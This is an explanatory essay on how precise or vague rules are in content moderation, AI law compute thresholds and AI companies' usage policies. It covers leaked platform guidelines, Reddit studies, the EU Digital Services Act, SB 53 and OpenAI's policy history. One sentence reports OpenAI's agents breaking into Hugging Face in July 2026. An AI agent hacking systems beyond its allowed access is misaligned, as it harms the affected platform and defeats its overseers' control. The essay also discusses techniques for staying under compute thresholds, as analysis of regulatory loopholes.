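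Facebook (2018) replied that its policies were public and carefully considered, and that human rights experts and former police officers took part in its meetings. It disputed the Times's claim that a paperwork error had let Ma Ba Tha, a Burmese extremist group, stay on the site. Facebook said it had banned the group in April, but conceded that one outdated training deck was still circulating. A company with 15,000 reviewers can therefore publish an accurate rule while some of its staff work from an old one.

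### TikTok's hidden preferences

The next leaks concerned TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In September 2019 the Guardian published guidelines that required moderators to suppress videos about Tiananmen Square, Tibetan independence and the religious group Falun Gong. Many of these bans took the form of general rules, such as one against distorting the history of any country. ByteDance said it had retired that version in May and now used local rules for different countries.

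That December the German site Netzpolitik reported that moderators had limited the reach of videos by people they thought vulnerable to bullying, including disabled users. TikTok admitted the approach was wrong and said it had replaced it. In March 2020 the Intercept published documents that told moderators to keep videos out of the app's main feed if the people in them looked ugly, had unusual body shapes or lived in shabby surroundings. TikTok again described the policy as an early attempt to prevent bullying, but the policy document said such videos would be less attractive to new users. The company also said most of the leaked guidelines were out of use or had apparently never applied.

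TikTok published a much longer version of its public guidelines in January 2020, between the second and third reports. Keeping moderation rules secret had mainly protected the company from criticism of preferences it couldn't justify in public. It had little to do with stopping users from gaming the rules. A user can't easily change her body shape to satisfy a moderator, and someone who wanted to discuss Tiananmen Square would gain nothing from a workaround that avoided the subject. An outsider who is told that a rule must stay secret to stop cheats can't check whether that is the real reason.

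### Rules for chatbots

By 2025 companies were also writing such rules for what their own AI systems could say. In August, Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages that set out acceptable answers for chatbots made by Meta, Facebook's parent company. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved it. The document allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It also allowed them to write arguments that black people are less intelligent than white people, and to produce false statements about public figures as long as they added that the statements were untrue.

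Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them, and called those examples erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the next day. Two weeks later Meta said it was training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss self-harm with them.

Business Insider obtained later guidelines for the contractors who rated the chatbots' answers, and reported in September that the guidelines barred romantic role-play involving minors. In February it had reported that Elon Musk's company xAI instructed the people training its chatbot to watch for "woke ideology". Such labelling guidelines can affect users more than a published policy does, because companies train their models on the labels.

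As with TikTok, the risk of gaming doesn't explain why Meta kept these rules from the public. Parents would have used a published version to object, and Meta changed the rules within days of a reporter's questions, which suggests that an objection could have worked sooner. But we should expect the record of leaks to show many corrected mistakes and very little gaming, whatever the true proportions, because journalists have a reason to publish embarrassing rules and people who find a useful loophole benefit from keeping quiet.

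### Why posts gather near the line

In a November 2018 note, Zuckerberg gave a different explanation for why people post close to the limit. Facebook's research suggested that, on average, people engaged more with content the closer it came to what the rules prohibited, even when they said afterwards that they didn't like it. This held for almost every category, including revealing photographs and posts that were offensive but not quite hate speech. He wrote that the pattern appeared wherever Facebook drew the line, so moving the line wouldn't remove it. He gave no figures for the size of the effect.

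If he was right, hiding the line does little good. Someone who runs a page and wants attention can post slightly more provocative material each week and keep whatever gets the most responses, and will end up near the line without having read the rules.

BNN Bloomberg's *Facebook changes algorithm to reduce viral posts* (2018) reported that Facebook's remedy was to show borderline posts to fewer people. Suppose a page earns $100 from an ordinary post and $150 from a provocative one that is barely within the rules. If Facebook halves the provocative post's audience, that post earns $75, less than the ordinary one. The penalty works even if the page owner knows exactly what the rules allow. It may work better if he also knows about the penalty, because otherwise he has to lose money to discover it.

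Facebook was slow to explain what it demoted. In September 2021, almost three years after the note, it outlined the types of content it showed to fewer people. They included clickbait, exaggerated health claims and low-quality videos, according to Dang (2021). The list came out a week after the Wall Street Journal reported that an earlier ranking change had rewarded outrage.

Demotion reduces a post's reach gradually as it nears the limit, so there is less reward for stopping just short. But it also penalizes people who have broken no rule, and it relies on software to select whom to penalize. Meta says the reduction may depend on how often the person has broken its rules and how confident its systems are in their predictions. A user whose audience shrinks can't easily tell whether Facebook has demoted her post or people have lost interest. Zuckerberg planned to let users turn off the reduction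 for their own feeds, since the posts were permitted.

### Telling people why

A platform can also explain each decision after making it, which shows users where the line is, one case at a time. Most of the research on this is about Reddit, where volunteers moderate thousands of separate communities and can remove a post silently or leave a message giving the reason.

Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, studied 32 million Reddit posts. Users who were told why a post was removed were less likely to have later posts removed than users who weren't. Explanations from automated programs worked about as well as those from people, so a large platform could provide them cheaply. But moderators chose whom to write to and may have picked users who seemed willing to learn. The researchers' statistical controls for differences between users can't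 rule this out.

In a companion survey of 907 people whose Reddit posts had recently been removed, 37% said they didn't understand why. People who had received an explanation or read the community's rules were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again.

The evidence about stating rules in advance is stronger. J. Nathan Matias ran an experiment in 2,190 discussions in Reddit's science community, which forbids jokes and personal anecdotes. A program randomly chose which discussions opened with a message listing the rules. The message raised newcomers' compliance by more than eight percentage points and increased the number of newcomers who took part by an average of 70%. Critics of vague rules would expect this rise in participation.

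Explanations may also affect onlookers. In *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2024) collected 85.5 million posts from two large Reddit communities over 13 months. People who had seen moderators explain a removal to somebody else later posted more than similar people who hadn't. Chinese journalists did the opposite when the authorities punished a colleague without giving a reason.

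In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023) studied automated enforcement on 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook's classifier scored each comment, and those just above a cut-off were much more likely to be deleted than those just below it. The two groups were otherwise nearly the same, so the researchers could attribute later differences to the deletion. In threads of up to 20 comments, deletion reduced later rule-breaking, even by other people. The deleted comment's author also broke the rules less, and this effect lasted longer than the drop in how much they commented. Hiding a comment instead of deleting it had no clear effect.

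None of these studies separates compliance from gaming the rules. They count how often moderators or software later removed a user's content, so a user who has learned to phrase insults that escape removal looks the same as one who has stopped insulting people. This probably matters little on Reddit, where many removals are for harmless faults such as a badly formatted title, and correcting the title is all the moderators wanted. It could matter a lot for hate speech, and researchers would have to ask independent readers to judge how harmful the later posts were, without being told who had received an explanation.

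### The European duty to explain

The European Union no longer leaves these choices entirely to platforms. Article 14 of the Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to others since February 2024. It requires companies to state their restrictions clearly in their terms of service and to describe the procedures and tools they use to moderate content, including algorithms and human review. They must also apply the restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately. The article doesn't specifically require them to publish a classifier's cut-off or every training slide.

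Article 17 requires a company to give users a specific statement of reasons when it removes their content, restricts its visibility or suspends their account. The company must give the facts it relied on, identify the law or contract term, explain why the content breached it, and say whether it used automation and how the user can challenge the decision. Demotion counts as a restriction, so a platform must also explain itself when it reduces a post's reach because of its content.

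In one exception relevant to gaming the rules, the legislators let companies remove deceptive, high-volume commercial content, mostly spam, without sending reasons. A spammer who posts thousands of variations could learn far more from the explanations than an ordinary user who loses one photograph.

Online platforms, except small ones, must also send their statements to a public database, with personal data removed. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined 353 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They found that the platforms only partly met the law's aims and that some entries conflicted with the platforms' own transparency reports. X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies. A platform can fill in the required fields with standard phrases that leave a user little better informed about her own post.

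Users have gone to court to get fuller explanations. Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, sued X after it made his account harder to find in searches. He had shared an article critical of a proposed EU law on child abuse material, and X's systems had apparently flagged the post as abuse-related by mistake. In July 2024 the Amsterdam district court ruled that X had violated Article 17 by failing to give him proper reasons. X had at first offered only general explanations, and he got more detail only after it had lifted the restriction.

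The European Commission supervises the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram's appeals systems broke a related duty, because users couldn't add explanations or evidence when they challenged a decision. That December it issued its first fine under the Act, ordering X to pay €120 million. The fine was for misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data, not for unclear rules or missing reasons.

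## Are numerical thresholds in AI law being gamed?

Legislators who wanted to single out the most powerful AI models chose to measure training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. Developers can estimate this number before training starts. For a standard language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters takes about 9 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens and about 1.02 × 10^25 to train on 17 trillion.

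The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25, between those two runs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses 10^26, ten times as much, and so does New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027. Developers of models above the European threshold must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. In California, anyone who has trained or begun training a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer", as National Law Review explains, and the heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

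Legislators chose compute because of scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves fairly predictably as developers use more operations to train it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that compute is also practical, because developers know it early and outsiders can verify it. A model's danger would be a more relevant measure, but experts disagree about how to measure it, and they can do so only after the model has been built.

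### A number with a standard behind it

The European threshold of 10^25 is a rule in Kaplow's sense, since legislators fixed it in advance, but crossing it creates only a presumption that a model meets the legal test. That test is whether the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. A developer that crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It may then argue that its model is an exception, which the Commission may accept or reject.

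The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. One criterion contains a second presumption, that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users there.

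A developer that stops at 9 × 10^24 therefore avoids the automatic presumption but may still face the duties. It still benefits, because the Commission has to notice the model and gather evidence before it can act. The Commission may also change the threshold as algorithms or hardware improve.

Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a firm that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes the legal provider of the modified model if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. If the firm can't find out the original figure for a model above the EU threshold, it uses a third of 10^25 instead. The Commission calls this criterion indicative, so it can make exceptions.

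The one-third threshold gives firms that modify models a lot of room. If the original model took 10^26 operations to train, a firm could use another 3 × 10^25 to modify it without reaching a third, although that is three times the European threshold for a new model. The original developer would still have duties for its own version, but it might not know about the modification.

### What bunching looks like

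When people adjust their behavior to stay under a threshold, cases pile up just below it and thin out just above. Economists call the pile-up bunching. They measure it by fitting a smooth curve to the cases far from the threshold, then comparing the number of cases the curve predicts near the threshold with the actual number.

In 2013, Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem studied bunching in Pakistan's income tax. When a self-employed person's income passed 300,000 rupees, the tax rate on all of it rose from 5% to 7.5%. Someone who earned exactly 300,000 kept 285,000, while someone who earned 301,000 kept about 278,400. A person above the threshold had to earn about 308,100 to keep as much as someone who earned 300,000.

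Kleven and Waseem found large, sharp bunching below thresholds like this one. But in the ranges where earning less would have left people with more money, 50% to 80% of the self-employed and about 90% of wage earners did not respond. Some may not have known about the threshold, and others may have had little control over their incomes.

The same arithmetic applies to a developer near the European threshold of 10^25 operations. Suppose the extra duties cost it $3 million, and each additional 10^24 operations is worth $1 million to it after the cost of training. If it had planned a run of 1.2 × 10^25, it would trim the run to just under the threshold, giving up $2 million to save $3 million. If it had planned 1.5 × 10^25, trimming would mean giving up $5 million, so it would go ahead with the full run. If all developers faced these figures, there would be no models between 1.0 and 1.3 × 10^25,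 and an unusual number just below the threshold.

The Commission's designation power would shrink this gap. If it designated one in five of the trimmed models, trimming would save only $2.4 million on average, and the gap would end at 1.24 × 10^25. A larger chance of designation would shrink it further, even if developers could not predict which models the Commission would pick. In this case, some unpredictability deters gaming, while most developers can still use the threshold as a clear starting point.

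### Why are so many Claude models under the line?

Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed this in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The count includes the later stages of training, according to a clarification that backslashN (2026) reported on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*.

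This fact is weak evidence of avoidance. Kaplan wrote that in many cases the models used "considerably less" than 10^26, and a company reducing its training compute to escape a law has no reason to go further below the threshold than it must. California's definition also weakens the motive. One model above the threshold makes the whole company a frontier developer, so keeping the next model below it avoids only the duties specific to that model. Anthropic already publishes detailed safety reports on models it releases.

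More efficient training could produce the same result even if no one was thinking about the law. In the LessWrong discussion, commenter Vladimir Nesov considered a model that needed 3 × 10^26 operations under older methods. If better methods made training three times as efficient, a developer could build an equally capable model with 10^26 operations. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in models' capabilities to algorithmic progress, which makes this explanation the more likely one.

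Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A company with that much money could presumably have afforded larger individual training runs, but the total also pays for experiments and for answering customers' requests, so it doesn't settle whether thresholds are being gamed. With a budget that large, the direct cost of complying with SB 53 is unlikely to have much influence on Anthropic's training plans. A small developer just under the European threshold has a stronger motive to stay below it.

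Distinguishing avoidance from efficiency would require data on the compute used in each training run, from many developers, before and after each law. Efficiency should shift the whole distribution downward, including runs far from any threshold. Avoidance should produce a cluster of runs just below 10^26 and a gap just above it, and this pattern should appear only after developers knew that a law was coming. The pattern should also be weaker among developers who don't operate in California or New York.

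Planning records would be even more revealing. If a developer planned a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations and cut it to 0.95 × 10^26 after its lawyers read SB 53, that is avoidance, even if its engineers were becoming more efficient at the same time. Investigators would also want to know whether the developer moved the saved compute to an activity that the law doesn't count, which would suggest an attempt to keep the capability while staying under the threshold.

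Public data are too poor for these tests. Nesov had estimated that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but concluded after Kaplan's disclosure that some of them were probably below 10^26. An error of that size would hide any ordinary bunching. There are also few models to count, whereas Kleven and Waseem could use the tax returns of a whole country. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reported that around 20 known models exceeded 10^25 at the end of 2024, and none exceeded 10^26.

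Some of the missing data may become available to outsiders. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed publishing how it allocates its compute and said it planned to give independent evaluators access to internal data. Total allocations won't reveal bunching, but evaluators with records of individual runs could look for it.

### Ways around the number

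Developers don't have to be gaming a threshold today for it to have loopholes. Pistillo and Villalobos describe four techniques that improve a model while adding little or nothing to its counted compute:

| Technique | What it does | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model further on selected data | Improves performance by about 2% once it uses 14.4% of the original compute |
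| Reusing a model | Uses one model to help train another | Saves up to about 90% of training compute |
| Expanding a model | Enlarges a trained model instead of starting again | Saves 20% to 76% of training compute |
| Using more compute per answer | Lets a finished model work longer on each question | Using 100 to 1,000 times more usually replaces about 99% of training compute |

Developers could game a compute threshold by reusing an existing model. If training a new model from scratch would take 3 × 10^26 operations, building on an existing one might achieve a similar result with 3 × 10^25, well below California's threshold. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, objects that a compute threshold encourages developers to get under it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous".

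Pistillo and Villalobos suggest fixing the thresholds rather than abandoning them. Under the US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, they would have counted fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original compute, and adjusted the calculation for models that developers had reused or expanded. SB 53 adopts a simple version of the first change by adding the compute from any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (a later stage that rewards a model for good answers) or other material changes to the total for the original run. The European guidelines also count compute used to generate artificial training data.

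Extra compute for each answer is harder to include in a threshold, because it depends on how people use a model after its release. Using it to get around the law is also expensive at scale. If an ordinary answer costs a developer one cent, an answer that uses 1,000 times the compute costs about $10. That is too expensive for a free chatbot, but someone who needs one good answer about how to break into a bank could easily afford it.

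Heim and Koessler respond to this kind of criticism by arguing that compute should serve only as an initial filter. Regulators should use it to decide which models to examine, then use tests of each model to decide what its developer must do. Some false alarms are acceptable in a filter, but missing dangerous models is a more serious problem, and greater efficiency makes it worse.

SB 53 has a slow procedure for reconsidering its definitions. The California Department of Technology must review them every year and may recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass. According to a July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer through regulations. Legislators removed that power before passing the bill. They acknowledged in the final law, reproduced in AGORA's *California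 SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models behind the frontier might later pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

The problem is more serious for international agreements. The LessWrong discussion began with the worry that monitoring only large computing clusters would miss capable models trained on smaller ones. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. If the most dangerous model at a given time still needs 10^26 operations to train, monitors can look for training runs of that size, even if older models have come to take much less compute to reproduce.

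Companies are considering other numbers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers limit themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Loss would reflect efficiency gains that compute doesn't measure. But as Kaplan points out, it doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning stage. A developer could therefore stay within a loss limit while making its model much more capable in that stage, unless the limit included other measurements, as Pachocki's proposal does.

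### The fight over "reasonable care"

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers of certain models to take reasonable care to prevent those models from posing an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Critics attacked both the bill's exact rule about who was covered and its open-ended standard for what covered developers had to do.

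The bill's May 2024 draft was also less exact about coverage. It extended to any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Because this definition depended on performance, developers could not have escaped it by training more efficiently, but they would have had to predict a model's benchmark results before training it. The final version was easier both to apply and to get around. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, along with some modified versions of them.

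Critics of "reasonable care" argued that developers couldn't know what it required. Courts can ask how a competent surgeon normally operates, but AI developers had few settled practices for a court to consult. A judge would also be deciding after a disaster, with hindsight. Developers who released their models for anyone to download objected in particular because they could not control what strangers did with them.

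Supporters replied that reasonable care was the ordinary standard in negligence law and that AI developers were already subject to it. Legislators had adopted the phrase in August 2024 to replace "reasonable assurance", which critics thought even more demanding. The bill also required written safety plans, which would have given courts something more concrete to examine. The standard was familiar, but nobody could say with much confidence how a court would apply it to an AI model.

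In his veto message, Newsom mainly questioned whether the law should depend on a model's cost and "number of computations" or on its actual risks. He also warned that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as larger ones. A test based on actual risks would catch such models, but it would bring back much of the uncertainty that developers had complained about.

An exact threshold and a vague duty can also make each other's problems worse. A developer just above SB 1047's threshold would have faced uncertain liability, while one just below would have had no duties under the bill. The more developers feared that uncertainty, the more reason they would have had to stay below the threshold, so vague wording could have increased bunching just below it.

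SB 53 reduced this contrast by replacing the general duty of reasonable care with duties to disclose. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the two thresholds for giving the law a clear scope, though it says the definition of a frontier model could be improved. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

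The law still contains vague terms. LexBlog quotes its definition of catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model could contribute to at least $1 billion in damage or to the death or serious injury of many people. Lawyers who agree on the dollar figure can still disagree about what is foreseeable.

Precise conditions can also exclude serious events when nobody games them. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Legislators had earlier narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

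Under SB 53 the developer also chooses how exact its own plan will be. The state can check whether a developer kept a promise to run a particular test before every release, but it will have trouble proving a breach if the promise was only "appropriate testing". Deliberate ambiguity can therefore protect the developer from the regulator, the reverse of its usual purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Scott Singer and colleagues, 2026) lists the amount of detail in these plans among the choices California must make in implementing the law.

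In November 2026, California published recommendations that would take some of that choice away from companies. Under the proposals in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies could no longer comply just by keeping vague promises they had written themselves, but the state would have to decide how exact to make the new standards.

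## What have AI companies told developers about borderline uses?

AI companies also write rules for the developers who build on their models. Changes to OpenAI's rules are unusually easy to trace because the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026) goes back to February 2021. OpenAI had opened its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use its models, in June 2020. At first, the company reviewed every app before launch and published labels showing roughly how likely it was to approve each kind. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and a few months later it moved to a general list of prohibited uses.

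### Labels and limits

In 2021, developers had to fill in a review form before launching an app built on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. The form asked how much text users could enter, how much the model could write back and what safeguards the developer had added. It also asked for a short video that included at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or a refusal, so every developer got a decision before launch.

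To help developers predict whether it would approve a use, OpenAI sorted uses into grades. It "almost always" approved some, "sometimes" approved others if the developer met certain conditions, and disallowed a third group. This was close to calibrated guidance, except that the labels had no numbers. The four-person firm in the earlier example, which would spend $30,000 for a chance at $100,000, needs at least a 30% chance of approval to break even. It would go ahead on any plausible reading of "almost always", but "sometimes" could mean 10% or 60%, so the firm couldn't tell whether to go ahead.

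Developers didn't take even the best label as a guarantee of approval. In *Exploring GPT-3*, a guide for programmers, Tingiris (2021) wrote that the only way to know whether OpenAI would allow an app was to submit it. Later in the chapter, in a passage that the publisher Packt has put online, he judged his own sample app "Almost-always approvable" because it answered questions only from a file he supplied. He added that this didn't guarantee approval, and looked for further safety measures to improve the app's chances.

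Developers had more trouble with the middle grade. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, jkane asked whether anyone had published an approved application for others to copy. An OpenAI employee gave no examples, but replied that the review was mainly about safety, that a high-level summary would do, and that OpenAI tried to give feedback when it turned an app down. Another developer thought some gray areas were reasonable, but couldn't tell whether an app in one was "likely to be approved" or "highly unlikely" to be. The same developer asked what counted as user input, and pointed out that one way of counting would let people get around the limit on summaries. The developer probably wasn't planning to exploit this gap, since they described it to OpenAI in public.

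Exact limits could be confusing too when OpenAI didn't make clear what to count. It sometimes approved summarizers that accepted at most a paragraph, which it defined as 150 tokens. In the forum thread *Confused with the use case guideline*, a developer asked whether this meant the total text from a user or the text in each request to the model. The developer came away thinking that OpenAI might approve an app that split a 600-token passage into four requests. On that reading, an app could summarize a whole book, one paragraph at a time.

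AI21, another company that sold access to language models, set an exact limit. AI21 Studio's *Usage Guidelines* prohibited developers from automatically posting generated text where more than 100 people might see it. As examples, the guidelines allowed a bot for a team's seven-person Slack channel but not a Twitter bot, unless a human checked every tweet. A developer with a 90-person channel could tell from the limit, without asking AI21, that a bot was allowed there.

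Examples wouldn't have solved every problem, because OpenAI kept changing what it allowed. In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a developer complained that new restrictions had ruled out a chatbot halfway through its development, and that the changes seemed "arbitrary". Another forum member listed the risks given in OpenAI's documentation, such as false medical information and encouragement of violence. The developer replied that these didn't explain why OpenAI also banned romantic conversation, even for a character in a game, and suspected that it wanted to avoid bad publicity. Developers can make a fair guess at how a rule will change if they know the reason for it, but this one didn't believe the reasons given.

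### From permission to self-assessment

When OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list for its API in November 2021, it listed nine kinds of content that developers must not knowingly generate. One was adult content, which it prohibited because its system couldn't reliably distinguish harmful uses from acceptable ones. OpenAI knew that this ban also covered acceptable uses, but the ban was not especially vague.

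Some of the exact limits targeted the wrong problem. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had capped the length of generated text out of concern about long disinformation articles. A pilot study then found that the caps had little effect on policy violations. By then OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, often in ways it hadn't expected to be common, such as promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. It also admitted that the lack of a clear policy had slowed its response to some misuse.

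On October 25, 2022, OpenAI adopted what it called an outcomes-based approach. Developers still had to register their apps, but they could launch as soon as they submitted the new form, provided the app complied with OpenAI's policies. Two weeks later OpenAI dropped registration and relied on monitoring. That same month it released ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot. An answer on its developer forum, *Is it allowed if I use the API*, had ruled out such apps because people might become attached to them or ask for medical or legal advice.

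In *New Open AI App Review Process*, developers welcomed the end of long delays after the October change, but one was wary of building an app for months and discovering only after launch that they had misunderstood the rules. Another wanted OpenAI to approve apps in principle beforehand. Under the old system, the developer of a storytelling app with fantasy violence got help by emailing OpenAI, according to the thread *How to get a review of an app idea before it's built?* The new system spared OpenAI from reviewing thousands of harmless apps, but developers risked wasting their work if they guessed wrong about what was allowed.

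### A general list of prohibited uses

In February 2023 OpenAI merged its rules on apps and content into its *Usage policies* (2023), which had no token limits or approval grades but were more specific about law, finance and medicine. In January 2024 it added guidance for particular services. In October 2025 it replaced this with a single set of rules for all its products, its *Usage policies* (2025), which it revised in November 2026.

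| Subject | February 2023 | October 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional advice | A qualified person must review tailored legal or financial advice; no diagnosing or giving treatment instructions | A licensed professional must have "appropriate involvement" in tailored advice that requires a license | The same condition, but only for people who build or offer AI tools that advise others |
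| High-stakes automation | No high-risk government decision-making | A human must review decisions in 13 listed areas | A human must review any step that materially affects a person's important interests |
| Computer attacks | No generating malware | No breaching others' systems, including "malicious or abusive cyber activity" | Unchanged |
| Training rival models | No entry | No entry | Detailed restrictions |

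The current policy is most exact about rival models. Developers may not use OpenAI's models to create training data for a substitute, score its answers or select its training tasks, even if somebody else does the training. Within those limits, they may use the models for research, software development and testing. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes these rules as a clarification of existing restrictions. By contrast, the policy doesn't elaborate on the phrase "unsolicited safety testing", so a company that sells security tests to website owners might not know whether it applies only to tests of OpenAI's own systems.

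Longer wording wasn't always more exact. The 2025 policy on high-stakes automation listed areas such as housing and insurance. The 2026 version defines the actions it covers at greater length, but the definition includes "other consequential interests", and the areas are now only examples. A landlord's software that schedules viewings was probably outside the old rule, since it doesn't decide who gets a home, but it's harder to tell whether the new rule covers it.

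OpenAI has also returned to approving some uses individually. It may exempt a partner from certain restrictions after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and any commitments to comply. Law enforcement bodies and platforms that resell direct access to its models now need approval, as national security bodies already did. Most developers still have to assess their own uses.

### Did OpenAI ban legal and medical advice?

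The October 2025 wording on licensed advice confused many people. In *OpenAI restricted from providing advice that requires professional licensing*, CLEAR, an association for professional licensing regulators, reported the wording as a new restriction on ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), some lawyers celebrated what they took to be an outright ban on legal advice, though ChatGPT would still draft a contract for anyone who asked.

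OpenAI replied that the rumors were false and ChatGPT's behavior hadn't changed. Karan Singhal, who led its health AI work, said that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice but could help people understand legal and medical questions. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* noted that earlier versions of the policy had contained a similar line, as the 2023 policy confirms. In *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, the law firm Baker Donelson called the updates significant but told clients that the tools would work as before.

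Some of the confusion arose because people read a rule for users as a rule for the model. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) distinguishes acceptable use policies, which restrict what customers do, from model behavior policies, which determine what the model will answer. A company can forbid customers to provide unlicensed legal advice and still let its model explain a lease. But the 2025 text prohibited using the service for the "provision of tailored advice", so a tenant asking ChatGPT about her own lease could reasonably wonder whether the ban applied to her.

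The 2026 wording largely settles the tenant's question, because she isn't building or offering a tool for others. It is less helpful to a start-up that sells lease advice, which can tell that the rule applies but not whether a lawyer must check every answer or only the templates. OpenAI didn't mention this rewording in its summary of the changes, so its reasons are unknown, although the confusion a year earlier is an obvious possible reason.

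### Five companies' terms

In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), Davidson, Burnat and colleagues compared the terms that five AI companies had in force in November 2025. They started with the clauses in Anthropic's terms, which were the most comprehensive, added any that appeared only in the other companies' terms, and sorted them all into 15 broad categories. All five companies prohibited illegal activities, incitement to violence or hatred, threats to child safety and abuse of the platform, but they differed on most other subjects.

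| Subject of the terms | Anthropic | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on computer systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Weapons development | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Privacy and identity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Misinformation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Policing and surveillance | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sexually explicit content | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
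| Conditions for high-risk uses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Categories covered, out of 15 | 15 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 7 |

The researchers drew the categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's headings, which partly explains why those companies have the highest totals. The table records only whether a company addressed a subject, not how clearly. Google covered ten categories, but with just a few specific clauses in each. Davidson and colleagues had trouble working out which of Google's several policies applied to its Gemini models.

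A clear term does not guarantee enforcement. xAI's terms already covered child safety when users made sexualized images of children with its chatbot, Grok, in the winter of 2025–26. xAI had no specific term against nonconsensual intimate images of adults, and neither did Anthropic or DeepSeek.

Davidson and colleagues were mainly concerned with researchers, who often study conduct that the terms prohibit. A security researcher needed OpenAI's approval to use its models for "national security or intelligence purposes", but the policy had no direct link for requesting it. The restriction could also affect a university project funded by a defense ministry. OpenAI separately banned predicting whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling". Davidson and colleagues thought this would rule out using the models to look for online signs of coming violence.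 That reading may be too strict, since a researcher who analyzes posted threats isn't relying solely on traits, but a cautious university might understandably refuse to allow the work.

Social scientists had similar doubts. OpenAI prohibited classifying individuals by their "social behavior" or "personal traits", which a lot of research on personality and online life does. Anthropic prohibited systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It is unclear whether this covers a study that sorts a million posts into happy and sad ones. Psychologists often mislead participants in experiments and explain afterwards, but several companies prohibited passing a chatbot off as a human, and Anthropic also prohibited deceptive techniques that distort people's behavior by impairing their decisions.

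Much of this wording closely resembles the prohibitions in the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply on February 2, 2025. OpenAI had updated its policies four days earlier to clarify prohibitions under "applicable laws". But the Act excludes AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Some of the gray areas may therefore have arisen because companies borrowed the Act's prohibitions without its research exception.

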